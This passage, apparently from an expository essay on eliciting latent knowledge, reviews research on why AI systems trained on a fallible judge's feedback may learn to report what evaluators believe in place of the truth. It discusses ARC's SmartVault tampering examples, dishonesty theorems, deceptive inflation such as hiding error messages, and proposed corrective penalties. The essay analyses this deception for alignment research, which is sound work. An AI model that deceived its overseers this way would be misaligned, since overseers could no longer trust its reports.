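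Some of the argument also applies less well to the reporter than to the planner. Turner limits the 2022 essay to reinforcement-learning methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. In the comments, he adds that when rewards are rare, most of the adjustments in one popular method of this kind come from the network's own estimates of future reward. In the simplest scheme for the SmartVault, every labelled answer contributes directly to the reporter's loss, so a systematic mistake in the labels has a more direct effect. Turner does think that losses, like rewards, shape a network's computations without giving it the goal of a low loss. But a human simulator can arise without that goal if training happens to strengthen that way of computing answers.

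Turner and ARC agree that perfect reward would not be sufficient. ARC's example is that the two reporters score equally well under perfect labels. Turner's example is an agent rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, so the reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. In the SmartVault's training data, the truth and what people believe coincide in the same way.

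ARC and Turner differ over how much weight to give the mere possibility of a bad outcome. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a 2022 contest for new training strategies, the breaker, who proposes counterexamples, may suppose that a model chooses whatever outputs minimise its loss. The contestant must then explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy would work anyway. Turner's account of reinforcement begins such an explanation, but it doesn't identify which computations training would favour in a given predictor. ARC says only that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

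In his strawberry article, Yudkowsky had already suggested a way to find out. Researchers would build a toy environment with a stand-in for User2 who makes systematic mistakes, and give the AI a way to press the button directly. They could then see whether the AI learned about strawberries or about the person labelling them.

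## What has been proved about training on a fallible judge's feedback

Friedl and colleagues proved three results that hold for every AI satisfying their assumptions, whereas Yudkowsky's toy environment would show only what one AI learned from one fallible judge. The proofs required exact definitions of terms that earlier writers had used informally.

### A diagram of agent and judge

The definitions use causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are utilities, the scores that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

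In the main example, an agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the agent's answer and *E* the engineer's best guess. The utility *U* is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. Arrows run into *U* from *D* and *E* but not from *Y*, because the engineer doesn't know *Y* and so can't score answers against it.

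A variable is observable for a decision-maker if it has an arrow into their decision. All other variables are latent for the decision-maker, who may still be able to infer them. Astronomers worked out where Neptune must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The latent knowledge that developers want to elicit concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions.

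Conditions may change after training. For example, programmers might start submitting code with subtler bugs. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it responds to every such shift with a policy that earns the highest possible expected utility. This standard is demanding, but the term can also apply to a limited set of shifts, such as those that occur in training.

An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable, so that *y* maximises

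P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*),

where *o* is what the agent observes and P_A is the agent's own probability model. Developers can reward truthful answers wherever they can check the facts. They usually can't see P_A, so they have no direct way to reward honest ones.

### When honest answers are also true

An honest football referee can wrongly call a player offside for two reasons. The linesmen may be right 99% of the time and mislead the referee in the remaining cases, or they may be infallible but the referee believes they took bribes and overrules them. The first theorem's conditions rule out both causes of error. If the agent's observations settle the answer with certainty and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

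The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every shift must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. Intuitively, if the agent were wrong about how one variable affects another, some shift would lower its score. If the agent loses at most δ in expected utility compared with the best policy, then for small δ the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to δ. Since the observations determine the true answer, an accurate model gives that answer a probability of 1. An agent whose error is below one half therefore gives the true answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

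The theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its own score. This condition fits a reporter answering training questions better than one whose answers decide which plan the SmartVault carries out. Real evidence also rarely settles a question with certainty, but a simpler argument for rewarding truth doesn't require certainty. If an agent earns 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, its expected reward is the probability that its answer is true, so it should expect to do best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. If an infallible video review checked every decision, even the suspicious referee would expect to do best by being honest.

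### A judge with predictable mistakes

Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of overflow bug 80% of the time, and the agent always recognises it. When the bug is present, the agent is almost certain that the code is wrong, but saying so earns an expected reward of only 0.2, while calling the code correct earns 0.8.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake like this learnable because, given what the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Their second theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which answers with what the evaluator would conclude. If the evaluator is human, the agent is a human simulator, but the evaluator could also be another AI.

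With these all-or-nothing rewards, training favors the false answer only if the engineer is more likely than not to make the mistake. If the engineer missed the bug only 20% of the time, "wrong" would earn 0.8 on average, and the honest answer would still be the better one to give. Less frequent mistakes can still distort the answers of a reporter that states probabilities. Under the logarithmic loss used in the example of the glass replica, it would do best to report a 20% chance that the code is correct, even if it were certain of the bug.

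The theorem applies to agents that obtain the maximum reward. Real training often doesn't reach that maximum, and an agent that gets slightly less reward can remain honest. An agent that is optimal only on the training data could also repeat the engineer's mistakes about overflow bugs and answer honestly about everything else.

### A judge who makes no mistakes in training

Suppose the training code is simple enough for the engineer to be right every time. The third theorem still allows failure if the engineer would err in even one situation outside training.

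The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer about the code with the goal of matching the engineer. The engineer makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both. An agent that always tries to match the engineer therefore has a perfect training record, even when its answers are judged against the truth. If a training strategy might produce any agent with a perfect record, it might produce this one. When somebody later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the agent calls it correct. Friedl and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

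### How much is impossible

This theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" in the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability. A strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

The theorem also covers only strategies that are "indifferent" between robustly capable agents. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This condition assumes much of the conclusion. The proof adds that an evaluation simulator is always among the agents with a perfect record. ARC had argued this informally for a predictor and a human who reason with Bayes nets, and the theorem extends it to any evaluator the diagrams can describe.

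The abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy could score only behaviour and still not be indifferent if the training algorithm had a known and reliable bias towards honest agents. The theorem does not exclude such a bias. It also does not exclude strategies that examine the agent's internal computations, since two agents can give identical answers in training but compute them differently. Developers might reward what they read from the activations or penalise computations typical of a simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work.

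Another assumption is that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. This strengthens the third theorem, because the risk remains even when everyone agrees on what "correct code" means. But it limits the first theorem, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that only make predictions, such as the proposed "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of that design. Its training data would record "the engineer said the code is correct" separately from "the code is correct". The system would treat the second statement as an unobserved possible explanation of the first and estimate its probability from all the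 evidence. The engineer's approval would then count as evidence about the code, not as the answer that training rewards.

This design avoids one premise of the third theorem, that the training objective is the evaluator's best guess. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also concede that the system could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and say the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved".

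### When the judge sees only part of the outcome

Lang and colleagues studied a judge who sees only part of what an agent does, and proved which kinds of behaviour the judge encourages by rewarding what looks good.

Let *J* be the average worth of a policy's outcomes and *J*_obs their average apparent worth. Some outcomes look better than they are, and others look worse. If *E*⁺ is the policy's average overestimate and *E*⁻ its average underestimate, then

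*J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

If the policy that looks best is not the best one, it has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the best policy, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. It therefore has a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

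Hiding error messages is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because it corrects a judge who thinks too little of the agent's work, but the correction does more harm than good. For example, suppose an agent installs a software package, and a successful installation leaves no message. A user who suspects that the agent skipped the job will reward it for printing a long log, even though the user would rather not have one. Judges who are too trusting reward concealment, but making them more suspicious is an imperfect remedy, because too much suspicion leads them to reward unwanted displays of work.

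### Correcting for what the judge believed

If developers knew what the judge believed after each observation, they could look for a reward function that explains the judgments in light of those beliefs.

Even with perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs and unlimited data, the feedback may not determine the true worth of each course of events. Let **B** be the table of probabilities that the judge assigns to each course of events after each observation, and let *G* be the true worths. The judge's choices depend on *G* only through the expected worths, **B***G*, so adding any *G*′ for which **B***G*′ = 0 to *G* leaves every choice the same. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines *G*, apart from a harmless constant, only if no reward function could produce such a change.

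For example, a successful installation produces the same screen whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the judge considers suppression and no suppression equally likely and values that screen at 4. The true values could be 4 in both cases, but they could also be 0 without suppression and 8 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to suppress error messages.

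Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial judge whose beliefs they knew. The standard method chose the wrong action in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback left the worths ambiguous. They also prove that without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worths.

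Real judges don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a vulnerability. Let λ_*i* be how strongly feature *i* is actually present, ε_*i* how strongly the judge believes it is present, and *R_i* how much the judge values it. Then

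judge's score = Σ ε_*i* *R_i*, and true worth = Σ λ_*i* *R_i*.

Developers use the scores and the beliefs to solve for the values *R_i*, then apply those values to the features that are really there.

Suppose an engineer gives 4 points to a valid piece of code without noticing that it has a vulnerability. If the engineer never notices a vulnerability in any example, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favours them would fit the scores perfectly. Now suppose the engineer notices a vulnerability in another valid piece of code and gives it −6. Validity is worth 4, so a vulnerability must be worth −10. The first piece of code was therefore also worth −6, even though the engineer gave it 4.

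The correction works when the beliefs that judges form are varied enough. It is enough that the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features that judges believed they saw in the examples. In particular, judges must sometimes notice each kind of fault that can occur, though they can miss it at other times. In the SmartVault, developers could show judges some tampering clumsy enough to notice, and the penalty learned from it would carry over to tampering that nobody could see.

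But to apply that penalty, developers would need to know λ, which includes whether a given plan really involves tampering. The method recovers what people value but not such facts. Lang and Forré propose taking the facts from the activations of a very capable model. A second version of the model would stand in for the judge, either prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training. Developers would fit a linear probe to predict the judge's scores from the second version's activations, then compute the reward by applying the same probe to the first version's activations.

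They call the imitation of the judge the most speculative part. A prompt may change a model's output without changing its internal representations, in which case the second version would not have the judge's blind spots. But the specified model of the judge's beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of true worths and human scores that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity.

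*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a simpler way to allow for a fallible judge by describing the judge to the model in words. The model checked users' answers to one-digit sums, and its training often rewarded agreement with wrong ones. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, when the prompt described an evaluator stricter than any the model had encountered, the model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

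## Improving the labels: expert operators, AI assistance and stronger evaluators

Developers could get their labels from someone who knows more than the judge, instead of correcting for what the judge failed to notice. If some labels recorded facts that an observer of the video would miss, a human simulator would get those cases wrong and a direct translator would get them right. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to obtain such labels, and for each they found a more sophisticated simulator that would still fit the data.

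### Labels from the person who did the tampering

A trusted person could run the SmartVault's actuators by hand, try to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then label the case. This operator does not need to be smarter than the observers, because remembering a trick is easier than guessing it. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working.

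If the operator's choice and the observer's three guesses are random, the observer considers the right vulnerability only 3% of the time. A reporter that imitated the observer would then get about 97% of these cases wrong, so training would strongly penalize it.

But the operator still thinks in ordinary human concepts, and an observer could understand the plan if someone explained it. A reporter could therefore learn to use those concepts to reason as well as possible from the video and the actions. It would check for all 100 vulnerabilities and find number 9. Perfect reasoning of this kind would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as the translator. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor can forecast the doctored footage only if it has worked out the trick, and that the reporter could then work it out too. If the predictor misses the trick, the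 translator also gets the label wrong. An operator could make the trick harder to work out, for instance by encrypting something, but the predictor might then miss it as well.

This reporter fails when the planner uses knowledge that no human has. An attack might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A human operator could take the same actions only by luck, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. The direct translator would report the tampering, but a reporter limited to human concepts would not.

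### Labels from people with AI assistants

People could close that gap by learning more. Christiano and colleagues call everything people do to improve their understanding "doing science", from reading books to running experiments, and they imagine AI assistants speeding it up. The assistants would have to be trustworthy, so some proposals would train them only on tasks that can be divided until a person can check the smallest parts directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants honestly explain what they find. An operator who had learned about the transistors could then carry out the attack and label it correctly, and a reporter limited to the old concepts would get that case wrong.

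The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. The difficulty is that reaching the same knowledge through steps people understand might take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second system could take much more computation.

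*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the original AI, so that developers have no economic reason to skip it. Within that budget, AI assistants may leave some of the predictor's knowledge unexplained. A reporter could then fit every label by reasoning with the best concepts people had acquired, and miss any tampering that depended on the unexplained knowledge.

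This counterexample shows only that the strategy might fail. Christiano and colleagues grant that someone might prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, though they do not see how. Many of the 197 entries to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest also relied on AI assistance. In *ELK prize results*, its review of the entries, ARC concedes that simulating people with ever better assistants might be too slow or complicated for a reporter to learn. Such people might also answer every question correctly, in which case simulating them would do no harm. But nobody had given an argument for relying on either possibility.

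### Adopting the best model that a search can find

If gradient descent finds knowledge more cheaply than science does, people could use a similar search to improve their own picture of the world. This proposal is called imitative generalisation. Let *z* be a proposed change to what people believe, such as a manual of new rules about the vault. An AI learns to imitate the forecasts that a person with assistants would make after accepting *z*. A search then looks for the *z* that maximises

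log P_H(*z*) + Σ log P_H(*v_i* | *a_i*, *z*),

where P_H stands for human probabilities and *v_i* is the video that followed actions *a_i*. The first term measures how plausible people find *z*, and the sum measures how well *z* would help them forecast the recorded videos.

For example, people might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rule about when the camera lens fogs up. Adopting the rule then subtracts about 10 bits from the score, using base-2 logarithms. If the rule doubles the probability that people assign to what actually happened in each of 50 videos, it adds 50 bits, so the search will rank it above no change.

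People would then use the winning *z* to operate the vault and label the results. The labels could reflect knowledge too expensive to gain through ordinary research. Christiano and colleagues consider this method even more speculative than AI assistance, but they again assume it works.

The hope is that *z* would add facts about things like transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the *z* that gives the best forecasts might contain no such concepts. It might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then forecast the footage extremely well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

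People could at least inspect the new model. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation unaided might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to familiar objects, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want a way to recognise the right match in any model, and they don't have one. If people label examples and train a reporter to find the match, the reporter may learn to simulate the people instead.

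### Ontology mismatch

A model's ontology is the set of things it treats the world as containing. Ontology mismatch occurs when these things do not correspond to human concepts. In the standard example, people think about solid objects and fluids, while an AI represents atoms in empty space. Both can be right about the vault, but the AI may have no variable for the diamond, so a reporter must identify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

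*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gave an early mathematical treatment of the problem. An agent's goals refer to the states of an old model, but the agent now uses a new one. The proposed translation, φ, gives a probability distribution over old states *t* for each new state *s*. If *U*(*t*) is the value of an old state, the value of a new state is

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*).

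If an arrangement of atoms translates to "diamond in the vault" with probability 0.9 and "diamond gone" with probability 0.1, and these are worth 1 and 0 respectively, the arrangement is worth 0.9.

The method derives φ from the structure of the two models, without using the names of their states. With a good φ, someone could translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with as little loss of accuracy as possible. This requirement would expose some bad translations. If φ translated a vault with looped footage as "diamond safe", the old model would predict that a guard sent to fetch the diamond would return with it, while the new model would predict that the guard would return empty-handed. But if the old model is crude, it will also make mistakes when the translation is right, so a failed prediction isn't enough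 to tell whether the model or the translation is wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything they can observe but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable must be a function of the other agent's variables if it meets certain conditions. Roughly, it has to account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and its value has to be recoverable from each part alone. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting these conditions if each part of the data contains thousands of flips, and the theorems allow for such approximations.

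This result gives some reason to expect that many everyday concepts can be translated. It is less reassuring about a hidden theft, because the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. A predictor that is much better than people also violates the assumption of equal predictions. Even if a translation exists, training may not find it.

Christiano and colleagues use atoms as a convenient illustration but do not think a mismatch over basic physics is very likely. If it did happen, scientists would have a good chance of tracing how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones. The AI's concepts might also be broader than human ones. For example, an AI might forecast the long-term future from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to individual people's beliefs.

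Christiano and colleagues worried far more about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor broader versions of human ones and people might not recognise them as concepts. The AI might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations with no clear levels. They pointed out that researchers looking inside large language models could recognise some structures but not many others. They acknowledged that this was weak evidence, because the unexplained parts might contain familiar concepts that researchers had not yet found. They were unsure whether finding the right correspondence made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

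Some questions still have clear answers when an AI's concepts differ from ours. Someone might ask, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may not represent the chair as one lasting object. But people use the idea of a lasting chair to explain why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone had secretly swapped in a matching chair, that explanation would be false, and the reporter should not give it.

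An AI can truthfully answer some questions about even a mistaken human concept. For example, people might believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, an AI that knows about viruses can reasonably tell these people that miasma was present, since the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. It should not say so if somebody poisoned the guests. But the concept is too vague for Christiano and colleagues to count a wrong answer about miasma against a training strategy.

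### Interpretations that merely fit the labels

A reporter could also misread the predictor without simulating a person. Training rewards any reading of the activations that matches the labels, and a large network allows many readings. As a rough illustration, suppose each set of three activations out of 10,000 gives one yes-or-no feature that might mean "the diamond is present". That gives about 167 billion features. If each feature's answers are random, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 labels, so roughly 159,000 features would fit by chance.

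With 60 labels, almost certainly no coincidences would remain. But a reporter could work out which answer a person would give, then choose an interpretation of the activations that makes that answer true. It would use the predictor's internal state every time without reporting what that state represents. More labels from the same person would not expose this. To rule out such a reporter, developers would need evidence of what the activations do inside the predictor, such as how changing them alters the forecast.

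Philosophers have studied a similar problem about how words get their meanings. *ELK Thought Dump* borrows their idea of a "radical interpreter", an imaginary being who does not yet understand a language but knows every fact needed to interpret it. If necessary, this being could compare the language with the physical facts. Developers can't train a reporter on those facts, because they have only their own observations and judgments.

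In a simulated vault, developers could look up where the diamond was. Some contest entries proposed training reporters on such simulations. The Alignment Research Center replied that it would be very hard to build simulations that were varied and realistic enough. If developers trained on both simulated and real vaults, the reporter might translate honestly only in the simulated ones. Developers could have an AI learn to generate better simulations, but they would then have to elicit that AI's latent knowledge to find out where the diamond was.

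### Reducing errors in the labels

Ordinary mistakes in the labels are a separate problem, because a human simulator can lower its loss by copying them. Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with a more forgiving loss. For each answer *A*, developers would generate an alternative *A*′. The reporter would receive a loss of 1 if a person judged *A* unambiguously worse than *A*′, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer in unusual words would then incur no loss, so the reporter could not lower its loss by predicting a person's phrasing.

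This loss does not work well for probabilities. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the vault and it stays, 10% may still have been a reasonable answer at the time, so it is not unambiguously worse than 90%. One solution is to have the reporter answer questions about specific outcomes sampled from the predictor. Developers could then estimate the probability by counting the answers across many samples.

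Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a confident label might be wrong. If the critic makes a person unsure, the person gives no judgment, which does no harm as long as enough confident cases remain. Christiano and colleagues think this should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe. They discuss error rates as low as one in a billion and do not regard that level of confidence as extraordinary, though it is a demanding target. A capable enough critic might also be able to make people doubt anything, so Christiano and colleagues would want a further safeguard, such as having AIs debate the point.

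If the reporter could learn from fewer labels, mistakes would have fewer chances to occur. But some ways of speeding up learning might favour the simulator. For instance, a reporter that reuses parts of the predictor could use its existing model of how people think. The hardest cases may also need many labels, because an honest translation between very different concepts could be complicated.

Developers could also check some labels more carefully than others. If a few examples are enough to make training produce a simulator, developers could look for them with methods that estimate how much each example affects the reporter's answers. They could then relabel or discard those examples. To do this, they would need some cases where the simulator and the translator are known to disagree.

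### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers might instead keep the imperfect labels and tell the model how good each evaluator was. Several contest entries proposed training on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model could learn to imitate *H*(*M*), an evaluator better than any in the training data but one that could still be fooled by some kinds of tampering.

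Marking every example with its evaluator's number would help, because a model that always imitated *H*(*M*) would fail to reproduce the mistakes of *H*(1). But the simplest way to fit the marked examples may be to learn how real evaluators with each number behave. If developers then enter a number that no real evaluator could have, the model may behave badly, for example by treating the number as an accident in the data.

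*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of this idea using descriptions instead of numbers. In one experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on political writing from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt described the perspective the text would take. In the test, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training.

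The team tested the model on 1,350 pairs of requests on opposite sides of the same topic. It was even-handed in 64.8% of them, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without descriptions. A model that saw the descriptions in random order scored 49.4%, so the gain did not come merely from adding text to the prompts. But the original model, which had none of the biased training, scored 82.0% when given the same request to be unbiased, although it refused requests more often. The descriptions recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. Two closely related AI models produced the training texts and the grades, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

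The team's experiment with one-digit sums has clear right answers, which makes it a better test of truthfulness. The model earned 1 for rejecting a user's wrong sum and *s* for agreeing with it, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt expressed *s* as a "suggestibility" of between 33% and 100%, and the main test used 0%. The model had not seen 0% in training, but whenever *s* was below 1, which was about half of the time, it had already earned more for rejecting the wrong sum than for agreeing with it. The fall in false agreement is therefore evidence that models can extend a pattern to stricter evaluators, but not that they would report a fact that every evaluator in training had missed, such as a hidden theft.

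Because the method describes each evaluator to the model, it avoids the objection that the model might learn to imitate a single better evaluator, but not the objection about evaluators who could never exist. The team discusses a similar worry, that the model may use a description only to infer which real evaluator is probably judging it, and so give little weight to an implausible description. The team is unsure, but expects the model to take descriptions at least partly at face value, because any information about the evaluator is useful in training when the model is uncertain who it is.

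The team also argues that developers can describe imperfect feedback more accurately than they can give perfect feedback. That seems reasonable for a known weakness, such as a tendency to reward agreement, but developers can't describe mistakes they have never noticed. In the SmartVault, the ideal evaluator would always know where the diamond was. Since none of the training labels would come from that evaluator, the model might answer as the best real labeller would and report that the diamond was safe.

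## Penalties meant to favour the truthful reporter

If a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers to every training question, developers can only tell them apart by something other than their answers, such as how complicated they are or how much computing they do. Christiano and colleagues would build such a difference into training with a regulariser, a penalty added to the loss. Training then looks for the reporter *r* with the lowest value of

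*L*(*r*) + λ*P*(*r*),

where *L* is the question-answering loss, *P* is the penalty and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same *L*, and the one with the smaller penalty wins however small λ is.

Errors in the labels make the size of λ matter. In the glass-replica example, copying people's mistakes lowered the simulator's loss by about 331. With λ = 0.1, the value in the illustrative code from Christiano and colleagues, the translator's penalty would have to be more than 3,300 lower than the simulator's to make up the difference. Developers can't keep raising λ, because a large enough λ favours a reporter that has a low penalty but gives wrong answers.

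Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties. For each, they describe a case in which the simulator could still win.

### Complexity

A translator seems simpler than a simulator because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, while a simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how each thing affects the others. Developers could therefore favour the translator by penalising the reporter's complexity, measured for instance as the sum of its squared parameters.

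But the translator may lose this advantage when the predictor describes the world in finer detail, as in the Game of Life example. To use invented numbers, suppose people have 1,000 concepts, and the rules connecting them take a million bits to write down, however detailed the predictor is. The translator doesn't need the rules, but it needs 2 bits for each predictor variable that makes up a typical object.

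| Predictor variables per object | Translator, all concepts (bits) | Translator, "diamond" only (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With more than 500 variables per object, the penalty favours the simulator. A possible remedy, shown in the third column, is to train a separate reporter for each question. A simulator would still need nearly all of the human model to judge where the diamond is, so the penalty would favour it only above 500,000 variables, instead of 500.

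Christiano and colleagues concede that no real predictor could keep adding detail forever, because the physical world is only finitely complicated. But they point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complex enough for an honest translation to be long.

### Computation time

The next penalty is on the time the reporter takes to answer. A simulator has to work through the human's model even for a single question, whereas a translator might look up what the predictor has already computed.

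The translator also needs time to look things up. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, almost any answer might involve consulting a great many of them. In the Game of Life version of the problem, the time the translator needs to check for an object is proportional to the number of cells in it, while the simulator works from coarse counts and its running time grows more slowly. But the translator has a lasting advantage, because it can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is going on, which are hard to compute. The time this saves may grow with the size of the predictor.

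Whether a penalty on computation favours the translator depends on the training questions. If they are all easy, the simulator never has to do much computation. Adding impossible questions wouldn't help either. For example, a camera might show an encrypted message, but a predictor without the key couldn't read it, so the translator would have no advantage. Developers would need questions that the predictor can answer, that would take a simulator a lot of computation, and that have no shortcut requiring less. Christiano and colleagues have no recipe for such a dataset but can't rule one out, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about complexity.

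### Reading late variables

A predictor presumably computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspicious. The third penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If the reporter's own computation didn't count, it could keep the penalty low by reading only the earliest variables and redoing the rest of the prediction itself.

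If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after he has left, the translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because what people will conclude depends on it.

The order can also be reversed. A more careful thief first rigs the camera so that no clue will reach the viewers, and takes the diamond only if the rigging has worked. Suppose the predictor computes the rigging at step 200 and the theft at step 900. At step 200 it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will answer "safe" 700 steps before the translator can answer. Training could produce this reporter if the shortcut gave true answers in the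 training cases and saved time on even some of them.

### Working with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would give meaningless answers in a predictor that used those variables for something else. A simulator needs only the predicted video and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Roughly, a reporter works with a predictor if a person finds its answers plausible given the video.

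One reason to do this is that a translator that works with few predictors narrows down which predictor you have, so some of its length is information you would otherwise need to describe the predictor. Suppose a predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe. The translator takes 4,000 bits and works with 2⁶⁵⁰⁰ of the possible predictors, so picking out the right one takes another 6,500 bits, for a total of 10,500. The simulator takes only 1,000 bits but works with 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ predictors, for a total of 10,900. The translator has the lower total even though it is four times as long.

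A simulator can get round the penalty by memorising the predictor. It checks whether it is attached to the memorised predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, which gives it the lowest possible penalty. In the example, memorising the predictor adds 10,000 bits and brings the simulator's total to 11,000, so penalising the reporter's length as well would still favour the translator. But if the predictor took only 2,000 bits to describe, the simulator would total 3,000 bits, less than the 4,000 bits of the translator alone.

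A predictor that simple might still be hard to translate if it modelled the world as atoms, because a few laws govern an enormous number of them. But a good predictor would also have to know the starting conditions, including what people are like, and these are complex. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this requirement makes the penalty work, but don't consider the question completely settled.

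### Inconsistent stories

A simulator chooses each answer to be convincing on its own, so its answers may look inconsistent when compared. For example, if two plans are almost identical and it reports tampering only in the one where people can see the tampering, someone might guess that it reports only what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly read one memory location. People notice this but don't know that it can corrupt the camera. They think such a plan has a 1% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond should appear safe about 2% of the time. The predictor has learned that the repeated reads can corrupt the camera and puts the chance of tampering at 49%, so it predicts that the diamond will appear safe about 50% of the time.

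The simulator has to explain the safe-looking diamonds using the human's beliefs. It attributes half of them to tampering and half to the vault stopping the thief, so it reports a 25% chance of each. It almost never reports both, since either would explain the video, but if the two were unrelated they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stopped the thief, with both occurring about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. A penalty on unexplained negative correlation would therefore count against the simulator.

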